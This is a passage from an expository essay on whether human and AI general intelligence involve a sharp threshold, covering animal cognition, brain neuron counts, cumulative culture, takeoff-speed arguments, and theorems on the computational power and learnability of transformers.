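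In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008), whose experiments on entropy had supplied some of Penn and colleagues' evidence, replied that they may be too quick to dismiss what animals can do. Penn and colleagues' conclusion is also less absolute than their title. They describe human and animal minds as differing in how closely they approximate a system that manipulates symbols by rules, and they accept that evolution leaves no unbridgeable gaps. That would allow for intermediate minds, even if no living species has one.

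### A single change in language

The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky think a single genetic change gave our ancestors an operation called Merge, which joins two elements into a unit and can then join that unit to something else. To build "Wendy ate marshmallows", Merge joins "ate" to "marshmallows" and then joins the result to "Wendy". Because Merge can apply to its own output any number of times, it can build an unlimited number of sentences from a finite vocabulary. Merge is the clearest candidate for a threshold in human evolution, since it is hard to imagine a partial version of the operation.

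Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, doubt that recursion is the key to human thought. People struggle with "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding, and some languages do not put sentences inside sentences. The paper also describes a study in which people and macaques learned sequences of symbols that fitted either a nested pattern or a simple ordering. American adults and children and Indigenous Amazonian adults tended to extend the nested pattern to new sequences. Macaques did so only with extra training, and birds of the crow family did at least as well as the macaques.

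Difficulty with the sentence about the senator is weak evidence against Merge, because a computer with little memory will also fail on deeply nested brackets, even if its program is correct. The results from macaques and crows are a bigger problem, because an animal without the operation should not be able to learn nested patterns however long it trains. Defenders of Merge can reply that animals often pass such tests using simpler strategies, and Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that this makes many of the results hard to interpret.

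### A scaled-up primate brain

Counts of brain cells give no sign of a break. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2013), in the collection *In the Light of Evolution*, describes a method that turns brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, which are much easier to count than cells in place. By this method, an average human brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is 10 or 11 times as large, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is 35 times as large. A rodent with a brain as heavy as ours would have only about 12 billion neurons.

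Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned whether anyone knows the human figure, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it against criticism of the method and the number of brains sampled. Even if the count were 20 percent too high, humans would still have more than twice as many neurons as chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel also estimates the numbers for extinct relatives:

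| Species | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 | Prediction from primate scaling |
| Gorilla | 33 | Prediction from primate scaling |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 | Skull capacity |
| Early *Homo* species | 50–60 | Skull capacity |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 | Skull capacity |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 | Skull capacity |
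| Modern humans | 86 | Cell counts |

The fossil species largely fill the gap between apes and people. Thomas Suddendorf argues in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) that human and animal minds seem discontinuous only because all our closest relatives have died out. The table fits this argument but can't confirm it, because nobody can give *Homo erectus* a matching test and the estimates assume that extinct species followed the same scaling rule as living primates.

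The total number of neurons is also a poor guide to intelligence across distant species. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, and the rest of the brain had about 6 billion. The human cerebral cortex alone has 16 billion, compared with 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark*.

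All this is good evidence against a radically new kind of brain, but much weaker evidence against a new kind of thinking, because brains with similar cells could still work differently. Deutsch, for example, guesses that an ape's brain could run the program of a human mind, so he has no reason to expect unusual neuron counts in humans.

### How more of the same could look like something new

Cantlon and Piantadosi try to explain how a larger brain of the same type could produce new kinds of thought. They attribute human uniqueness to information capacity, the amount of information that a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. Species differ in this capacity even on simple tasks, such as learning that food is always under the odd one out of three objects. Cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800 trials. To reach 90 percent accuracy, monkeys took 3,508 trials,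 chimpanzees 2,208, children aged three to five 203, and six-year-olds 96. The children had already learned to talk, so the comparison mixes inborn capacity with the effects of upbringing.

More memory could make a difference in kind because a mind that can hold only a few items cannot detect some patterns. For example, nobody can tell from ABA alone that ABAB repeats. Cantlon and Piantadosi ran a model that searches for the shortest program that generates a given sequence. For sequences of up to four or five items, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner could only memorize it. With longer sequences, the model began to find rules that it could extend to new cases. A small increase in memory can therefore allow a learner to find rules when it could previously only memorize.

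A comparison between a child and a bonobo fits this account. Both learned from infancy to communicate with a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", but had trouble with requests that involved two objects, such as to give someone both peas and sweet potatoes.

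Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*) as its input length *n* grows, it can recognize only the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can. If memory grows faster than that, the machine can recognize more. This is a real threshold that depends only on quantity, but it is of limited use for comparing species, because ape and human brains both have a fixed amount of memory and so, without outside aids, are on the same side of it.

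This account has trouble explaining the baboons that failed with two icons. If their only problem was limited memory, two icons should have been easier than 16. Cantlon and Piantadosi allow that species with different capacities may learn different ways of solving the same problem, which could explain the result. But that brings them closer to Penn and colleagues, since the baboons would then be thinking about the task differently from humans. The two groups would still disagree about where that difference came from. Children offer some evidence that it can come gradually. Those under four usually fail to match relations unless someone gives them a word for the relation. Chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different" also do better.

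### General intelligence in other animals

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the dimension that best accounts for this the general factor. In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed the search for a similar factor in other animals. They concluded that the evidence was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still had to show that the factor measures general intelligence.

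The mouse results look strikingly human. One factor accounts for 38 to 43 percent of the variation in mice's scores on a set of five learning tasks, as *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports, and *A Modular Mind?* gives a human figure of about 40 percent. Part of this is arithmetic. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, then the main dimension (the first principal component) accounts for a share of

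$$\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

The share of variance explained by the first component depends partly on the number of tests, so the mouse and human percentages are not directly comparable. Five completely unrelated tests would still give 20 percent. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, 2020), a meta-analysis of 555 correlations across animal studies, found an average correlation of only 0.185, which would give 35 percent with five tests.

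*General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) objects that the general factor is a statistical abstraction, not a feature of any animal's mind. Sick or frightened mice will do badly on every test, and that alone would produce a general factor. The factor also describes differences between members of a species, so a strong factor in mice would not mean that mice are versatile. The animal studies weaken the idea that only humans have anything general about their minds, but they don't measure how large the gap is between mice and people.

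### Culture that accumulates

Humans may have pulled ahead of other animals without a large change in individual minds. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that human brilliance comes less from inborn brainpower than from sharing information within communities and across generations. If so, a small improvement in learning from others could greatly increase what a group knows. Suppose each generation discovers ten useful things and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If the share is 50 percent, the group's knowledge levels off at 20 things. At 90 percent it levels off at 100, and at 99 percent at 1,000, even though individuals are no more inventive.

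Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy take this idea a long way. Penn and colleagues quote their suggestion that a child who survived alone on a desert island would grow up thinking much like other great apes. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes that grow up among people do not catch up with children. The bonobo with the keyboard had much the same teaching as the child but benefited far less.

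Archaeology also suggests that people can have abilities long before their achievements show it. Beads, ochre and other cultural objects go back as far as 300,000 years, but cave paintings, figurines and eyed needles became much more common about 50,000 years ago, according to *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development*. Finds in Africa now point to gradual development rather than the arrival of modern minds at the later date, as some archaeologists once believed. Denser populations may explain much of the apparent sudden increase. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports that sequences of signs made by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe could encode about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of Mesopotamian writing that appeared more than 30,000 years later.

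People were probably mentally capable of writing long before they invented it. Deutsch would attribute the delay to cultures that suppressed new ideas, while a believer in cumulative culture would attribute it to small, scattered groups that kept losing what they had learned. Under either explanation, the sudden growth of technology in the last few thousand years is not evidence that minds changed suddenly at that time.

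### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that human evolution is a poor precedent for abrupt improvement in AI, though people who expect such improvement often cite it. Evolution selected chimpanzees' ancestors for survival and reproduction. Skill at technology, science or passing on knowledge contributed little to either, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills could go unused for millions of years. Once the skills began to help with survival and reproduction, evolution could improve them quickly from a very low starting point. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so they should find the simple improvements early and make steadier progress. On this argument, an AI halfway to human ability would be far more useful than a chimpanzee, because its developers would have designed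 it to be useful.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo questions whether people will keep finding every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. This is the strongest reply to Christiano, because developers do not select directly for general usefulness either. They train language models largely to predict text, and they judge progress by tests they already know how to write. If some ingredient of general intelligence improves neither prediction nor test scores until it is nearly complete, developers could miss it much as evolution did. Christiano also grants that a simple change to a chimpanzee-like mind might produce an enormous gain, and denies only that developers would leave such a change undiscovered for long.

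A comment quoted in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* defends Christiano by pointing out that evolution is shortsighted. Natural selection favors traits that help immediately, and culture may not help at first, whereas people can pursue an ability for its later uses. This is a good reason to expect developers to close gaps they know about, but a weaker reason to expect them to find an ingredient nobody has thought of. Ngo found the considerations speculative and became only slightly more inclined to expect very fast progress.

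Quintin Pope makes a related argument about culture in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In other species, most of what an animal learns dies with it, and only genes carry improvements forward. Humans overcame this obstacle when they began to pass on what they learned, and AI does not face it in the same form. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* replies that an unusual trait in modern humans need not have caused their success. For example, chihuahuas are unusually harmless compared with wolves, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they arose because their ancestors were unusually harmless.

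### A sample of one

Bakshi accepts that humans are the only case of general intelligence available to study. The human case proves that general intelligence is possible and that a brain with primate-style cells can support it on roughly 500 kilocalories a day, but it isn't enough to identify the cause. Compared with apes, humans have more neurons, larger working memories, recursive language, better relational reasoning and richer culture. If any one of these five differences, or any combination of them, might have been decisive, there are 31 possible explanations, and the human case fits all of them.

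We also can't tell from one case how likely technological intelligence was to evolve, because only a species that had evolved it could ask the question. People often infer that it must be extremely hard to evolve because it arose only once, an assumption that *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* examines. It may instead be easy to evolve, but its benefits may seldom outweigh its disadvantages.

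Looking at the components of human intelligence separately gives a larger sample. The ancestors of crows and primates separated more than 300 million years ago, yet crows and their relatives can match pairs by whether the items are the same or different, and can learn nested sequences. Unless simpler strategies explain these results, neither ability depended on a change that happened only in humans.

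## What can a transformer compute in principle?

Deutsch, Ruthenis and Hassabis all compare minds with universal computers, which raises the question of whether today's AI models are universal computers themselves. Theorists have proved that a transformer falls far short of universality in a single forward pass, but that it becomes more powerful the more notes it can write and reread. These proofs cover what a transformer could compute with the right weights, not whether training would find those weights.

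### One pass through the layers

Theorists usually study a forward pass by comparing it with a circuit, a network of simple gates that takes in bits and outputs a yes or no. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is how many operations must happen in sequence. In the class AC0, the depth stays fixed as the input gets longer, the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length, and every gate computes AND, OR or NOT. The class TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

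*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute each operation inside a layer. The most demanding operation is attention, in which each position takes a weighted average over many others, because averaging a long list of numbers requires majority gates. Joining these small circuits layer by layer gives one larger circuit, whose depth depends on the number of layers and so does not change with the input. The argument allows the number of digits in the network's numbers to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. If the number of digits is fixed, an AC0 circuit can compute the whole pass.

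Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, illustrates the difference between the two classes. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute it, so a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of digits can't compute it in one pass for strings of every length. Parity is easy to compute with majority gates, because adding constant inputs to a majority gate turns it into a test for whether at least *k* of the bits are 1. Among four bits, the number of 1s is odd if it is at least one but not at least two, or at least three but not at least four. A million bits need about a million such tests, but they can all run in parallel, so the circuit is no deeper.

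TC0 includes multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers of any length, but it seems to exclude long computations in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose that five cups in a row hide five different objects, and someone repeatedly swaps two cups. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a machine with 120 internal states can track the objects by reading one swap after another. A parallel computer can finish sooner by finding the joint effect of each consecutive pair of swaps, then combining those results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds of combining and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, whereas a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

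TC0 circuits can track four or fewer objects with a shortcut that uses only a few stages of counting remainders. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. If one forward pass could track five objects through any number of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

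Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody had proved it by the summer of 2026. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), mathematicians have not proved any specific problem to be beyond TC0 circuits of more than a small constant depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some power of the input length. So it takes unproved assumptions to conclude that one pass can't track five objects, find whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets, or solve systems of linear equations. The limit on parity with a fixed number of digits has been proved without such assumptions.

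These gaps may close soon. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about circuits that add and multiply numbers. Fortnow (2026) points out in *VP ≠ VNP* that the result does not separate the ordinary classes, because such circuits may be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. He thought that the most famous question, P versus NP, was far out of reach. Aaronson (2026) disagreed a day later in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. OpenAI had just proved a lower bound on how much computation matrix multiplication requires, a problem he had never expected to be much easier than P versus NP, and he now felt that a proof that P ≠ NP was not far off. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would turn the belief about the five cups into a theorem, but it would not change what any existing model can do.

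### Power by the number of steps

A transformer can track the cups if it writes down the new arrangement after each swap. The next forward pass then needs only that arrangement and the next swap, so *n* swaps take *n* passes. A person watching a shell game also follows it one swap at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much each extra amount of writing adds. Let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be the class of problems that some transformer can solve by writing about *t*(*n*) intermediate tokens, up to a constant factor, when the input has length *n*. Let TIME(*t*(*n*)) be the class that a Turing machine can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. Then

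$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The tilde means the formula ignores logarithmic factors. The right-hand side holds because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the number of steps in the simulation grows roughly as the square of the text's total length.

The left-hand side is more surprising, because a transformer has no tape and can't erase anything it has written. At each step, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol the machine writes and the direction the head moves. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last step when the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. For example, if the head starts at the first cell and moves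 right, right and left, it is back at the second cell, which holds the symbol the machine wrote at its second step.

Attention complicates this because it computes averages, not sums. The head's position comes out divided by the number of steps so far, so position 3 appears as 0.3 after 10 steps and 0.15 after 20. Merrill and Sabharwal pair this number with 1 divided by the number of steps, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). Transformers already contain an operation that rescales lists of numbers to a standard size, and it makes these two pairs identical because they point in the same direction. The transformer can then compare two positions by multiplying their rescaled pairs entry by entry and adding the results, which gives exactly 1 if the positions are the same.

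But different positions can also give a value very close to 1. Positions 3 and 4 give about 0.997. Positions 1,000 and 1,001 fall short of 1 by about 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, and neighboring positions near a million by about 5 × 10<sup>−25</sup>. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 decimal digits, which is enough to detect the gap at position 1,000 but not near a million. The proof therefore lets the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the text's length. It also assumes an idealized form of attention that ignores every position except the best matches.

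With those assumptions, the number of steps determines what a transformer can do:

| Intermediate steps | Steps when *n* = 1,000 (ignoring constant factors) | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Linear | 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the five objects |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also find whether a route connects two points in a one-way network |
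| Polynomial | 1,000 to any fixed power | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | No limit | Everything that any computer can do |

Merrill and Sabharwal could not find any concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Their bound for that case was slightly looser than the one in the table, which comes from later work that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe. A linear number of steps is enough for all regular languages, which are the patterns that finite-state machines can recognize. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this is a real gain over a single pass.

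The polynomial case was the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard class of problems. But if the number of steps grows as the cube of the input length, an input of 1,000 tokens would require a billion forward passes, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

### Why no step budget is enough

The table leaves open whether more steps always help. Perhaps a quadratic number of steps is no better than a slightly smaller number, or some modest budget already suffices for every problem a computer can solve. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, ruled this out. They proved that

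$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

for every ε greater than 0 and every reasonably well-behaved budget *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*. The symbol ⊊ means that the larger budget solves everything the smaller one does and at least one problem more. For example, *n*<sup>1.01</sup> steps can solve a problem that *n* steps can't, even if the smaller budget gets any constant factor of extra steps.

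The usual way to prove such a result is to build a machine that simulates every machine limited to the smaller number of steps and gives the opposite answer. Le and colleagues saw no natural way for one transformer to take another as its input and simulate it, so they used the corresponding result for Turing machines. A Turing machine needs at most about *r*<sup>3</sup> time to simulate a transformer that takes *r* steps. A 1965 theorem implies that Turing machines can solve more problems in *r*<sup>9</sup> time than in *r*<sup>3</sup>, and a transformer can simulate a Turing machine that runs for *r*<sup>9</sup> time in *r*<sup>9</sup> steps. So transformers can solve more problems in *r*<sup>9</sup> steps than in *r* steps.

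That leaves a wide gap between *r* and *r*<sup>9</sup>, which the proof closes by padding the input with meaningless symbols. It assumes, contrary to the theorem, that a transformer can solve in a linear number of steps any problem it can solve in a quadratic number. If a transformer can solve a problem in *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, an input of 10,000 tokens takes up to a trillion steps. Adding a million asterisks makes the input about a million tokens long, and a trillion is about the square of that length. A quadratic number of steps is therefore enough for the padded problem, so by the assumption a linear number, about a million, is also enough.

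Without the padding, the transformer can write the asterisks itself at the start of its chain of thought. It needs a million steps to write them and about a million more to solve the problem, far fewer than 100 million, the square of the original length. A quadratic number of steps is therefore as powerful as a cubic number. Padding by larger amounts extends the equality from *n*<sup>3</sup> to *n*<sup>5</sup> and then to *n*<sup>9</sup>, which contradicts the earlier result that *r*<sup>9</sup> steps are more powerful than *r*. Most of the technical work in the paper goes into making the transformer ignore the asterisks, since attention would otherwise include them in its averages.

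No fixed budget is therefore enough for every problem. If a developer allowed a million tokens of thought per question, the budget would be less than *n* for any input longer than a million tokens, and a transformer with a budget of *n*<sup>1.01</sup> can solve problems that one with a budget of *n* can't. Budgets that grow as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>100</sup> fall short for the same reason. For any such limit, there is always a larger one that would let a transformer solve more problems, and the transformer is Turing complete only if there is no limit.

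The theorem has little practical bearing on how long a model should think. The factor *n*<sup>0.01</sup> does not reach 2 until *n* is about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the problems that separate Turing machines with different amounts of time are usually artificial. The theorem also doesn't apply to budgets smaller than *n*, where padding fails, although Le and colleagues expect a similar result there.

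### Can one transformer do it all?

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that a single transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of digits is not Turing complete, even with unlimited chain of thought. It can't even do arithmetic on expressions of every length. For example, the sum 1 + 1 + ... + 1 has a different answer for each number of terms, but beyond some length the transformer can no longer tell all these sums apart. This is because rounding makes the signals that mark each token's position repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero.

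Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, show how rounding destroys information, using the example of a very small number format in which 9 rounds to 8. A count that goes up by 1 each time gets stuck at 8 in this format, so eight items and eight thousand items look the same. Ahvonen and colleagues studied the original transformer design, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output, with fixed precision and no position signals. Such a transformer can check whether a text contains exactly five *a*s, but not whether it has more *a*s than *b*s. If it writes forever, it eventually repeats a fixed sequence in which no token appears twice, so it cannot keep printing the digits of π. Much of this weakness comes from leaving out position signals, which practical language models usually have in some form.

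More digits do not fully solve the problem, because attention also dilutes information. Qiao and colleagues consider a transformer with unlimited precision and *L* layers, and change one token of an input of length *n*, other than the last. They prove that the transformer's final scores for the next token then change by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where *C* is a constant that depends on the transformer. The weights of a fixed transformer put a limit on how strongly it can prefer one position to another. A single position among *n* therefore gets a share of attention no larger than some constant divided by *n*. Suppose that the first token changes. After one layer, the effect at position *i* is about 1/*i*. A second layer averages these effects over all positions, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* is about ln *n*, the effect at the end is about (ln *n*)/*n*. Each further layer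 contributes at most one more factor of ln *n*.

With four layers and *C* set to 1, the bound falls quickly:

| Input length | Largest possible change in the scores |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.078 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0026 |

In parity, changing any one bit reverses the answer, and in arithmetic, changing one digit usually changes the result. If the transformer must always prefer the right token by some fixed margin, it will fail on long enough inputs, because changing one bit or digit barely moves its scores even when it changes the right answer. Without that requirement, Qiao and colleagues could prove only a weaker result. If training spreads the possible weights smoothly over a range, and each input has a limited number of acceptable chains of thought, the probability of getting a transformer that never fails is zero. One mistake on one astronomically long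 input counts as failure, so this result is weaker than it sounds. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing complete if none of these conditions applied.

The bound also has little relevance to deep networks at practical lengths. For a transformer with 32 layers, the expression (ln *n*)<sup>31</sup>/*n* rises until *n* is about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> and doesn't fall below 1 until *n* is about 10<sup>68</sup>. A model of that depth might still lose track of details in a long document, but this bound would not explain why.

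The earlier completeness proofs and the new incompleteness proofs are consistent because they concern different machines. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the arithmetic becomes more precise as the text gets longer, and attention can pick out one position from any number of others. Qiao and colleagues regard constructions of this kind as a family of transformers, with a suitable member for every maximum length, and ask instead for a single transformer that works at every length. Design details also matter, since Qiao and colleagues cite other constructions in which transformers of constant size and precision are Turing complete under suitable assumptions.

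### Adding a memory

Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent built from transformers with finite precision can be Turing complete. Their agent has a memory outside the network, which at first holds only the problem. One transformer checks whether the work is finished. If it isn't, a simple tool passes the relevant information to a second transformer, which carries out one operation. Another tool writes the result back to memory, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle simulates one step of a Turing machine. The tools are the same for every Turing machine, and a single transformer with suitable prompts can do the work of both transformers.

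Neither transformer needs more digits or layers for longer computations, because the memory holds everything that grows. This memory serves as the Turing machine's tape, and developers can enlarge it without changing the network.

To test whether this helps in practice, Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic problems with between 1 and 30 operations. Each model either answered in a single response, where it could reason in writing, or acted as an agent that chose one operation at a time and wrote the result back to memory. On problems with 30 operations, working as an agent raised the models' accuracy by 18, 23 and 35 percentage points. GLM4.5-air gained the most, and its overall accuracy rose from 73 percent to 83 percent. Its mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, while its incomplete or wrongly formatted answers rose from 11 to 90. On short problems, the agents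 sometimes did no better or did worse, because an error in any one of their steps could spoil the answer.

These expressions are far too short to test theorems about unlimited length. Thirty operations are nowhere near enough to exhaust a modern model's precision, so the single responses must have failed for ordinary reasons, such as mistakes in the order of operations. The experiment is better evidence that models are more reliable when a task is split into small steps and the results are stored.

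### Universality and intelligence

Formal universality requires little of a transformer. In the proof for agents, the transformers do little more than look up the next move in a finite table of rules, which a short piece of ordinary code could also do. A system with weights set by hand for this purpose could in principle run any program but could not hold a conversation. It would learn from its work only if the program it was running could learn.

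Universality also can't explain the differences between AI models. Two of the three models that Qiao and colleagues tested have only 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is tiny by 2026 standards. In a loop with enough memory, a transformer of that size and the strongest model in the world could both be universal, but the strongest model is far more useful. Part of the difference is reliability, which the theorems assume. If a model gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, and no one corrects its mistakes, it has only a 37 percent chance of completing a thousand steps without an error. The theorems also assume that the model is given a procedure, but much of the difficulty of an unfamiliar problem is finding one.

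The low-threshold view fits these results most easily of the three views of general intelligence. A real threshold separates a single forward pass from a system that can loop indefinitely with a growing memory. Crossing it takes only simple tools, and any system with limited time still gains power gradually. Ruthenis can accept all this, because he identifies general intelligence with a planner. But none of the theorems is about planning, so they can't support his claim that the planner is all or nothing.

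The limits on transformers are equally weak evidence that a model lacks general intelligence. People also make mistakes in sums with a million terms, and they use paper for much shorter ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta see connecting such results to the behavior of trained models as a central challenge. A proof that suitable weights exist also puts no limit on how much experience training would need to find them, which is what matters under Chollet's definition.

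## Which of those computations do transformers learn?

A model can learn a rule that fits its training examples but fails on other inputs. Suppose a model learns to add by working out each digit of the answer from that column and the five columns to its right. Carries rarely travel further than that, so the model will get fewer than one in 10,000 random ten-digit sums wrong, but it will fail on 999,999 + 1. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) call this kind of rule a statistical shortcut. They contrast statistical learning, which aims for a low average error on inputs like the training examples, with exact learning, which aims for the right answer on every input.

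Nobody can test every input, so researchers usually test length generalization, the ability to solve longer instances of a problem than any in the training examples. A model that relies on shortcuts will usually fail on inputs twice as long, while one that has learned the procedure should still succeed. But the test can mislead. Some shortcuts work at twice the training length but fail on even longer inputs, and a model that has learned the right procedure may fail because training never covered the signals that mark the later positions.

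György and colleagues argue that general intelligence requires exact learning, because one wrong step spoils a deduction. As evidence, they cite the failures of the language models of the time at simple word problems and at counting. They grant that newer models often fixed the reported failures, but point out that researchers kept finding new ones of the same kind. If they are right that exactness is required, at least one part of general intelligence is all or nothing. But people would fall short of this standard too, so it is too strict a test of general intelligence.

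### A programming language built on counting

In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested whether the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks patterns by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognize them, predicts length generalization in neural networks. The hierarchy predicts it poorly for transformers. They have great trouble learning parity, which is near the bottom of the hierarchy, but can learn to recognize a run of *a*s followed by equally long runs of *b*s and *c*s, which is much higher up.

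*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced a better guide, a small programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position and count how many positions so far meet some condition. It can also add, subtract or compare counts, and combine yes-or-no answers. A transformer can run any such program. Attention spread evenly over all the positions so far gives the fraction that meet a condition, and comparing two fractions of the same total gives the same result as comparing two counts.

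This is the program for checking that brackets balance, applied to the string "())(":

| Line of the program | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2. Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Is line 2 greater than line 1? | no | no | yes | no |
| 4. Number of times line 3 has been "yes" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Is line 4 zero? | yes | yes | no | no |
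| 6. Are lines 1 and 2 equal? | no | yes | no | yes |
| 7. Are lines 5 and 6 both "yes"? | no | yes | no | no |

The program's answer is the value of its last line at the last position, so it rejects this string. The string has two brackets of each kind, but the third bracket has no open bracket to close. The same seven lines work for brackets nested to any depth. No C-RASP program can compute parity, because the language has no way to find the remainder when a count is divided by two.

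Theorists have studied an idealized learner that always picks the simplest transformer that fits every example up to some length. They proved that if a problem has a C-RASP program and the training examples are long enough, this learner will also get longer inputs right. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out that the original theory put no bound on how long the examples must be, and that later work showed such bounds to be uncomputable for C-RASP in general.

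Training results fit the theory fairly well. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) worked out which of the patterns that finite-state machines can recognize have C-RASP programs. They trained small transformers on 125 finite-state patterns, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for patterns with a C-RASP program, but usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols for the rest. These results come from the best runs for each pattern, so they show what training can achieve but not how well a typical run does.

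Two patterns that look almost the same can fall on opposite sides of the line. Transformers generalize on strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, but not on strings built from *ab* and *aabb*. The second pattern is harder because counts can leave out something that matters. After *aabba*, the next letter can be *a* or *b*, but after *abaab* it can only be *b*. Both strings contain three *a*s and two *b*s. Whether another *a* is allowed depends on which letter came just before it, and a program that only counts has no general way to look up the latest of several letters. (Yang and colleagues had removed the signals that mark positions, which might have helped.)

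### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is easy for circuits with majority gates, so the TC0 limit does not rule it out. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained a four-layer transformer on the parity of 8-bit strings. There are 256 such strings, and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, so each string appeared about 256 times. In five runs, the network's accuracy on its own training examples was between 49.7 and 59.1 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing and 100 percent for a lookup table with 256 entries.

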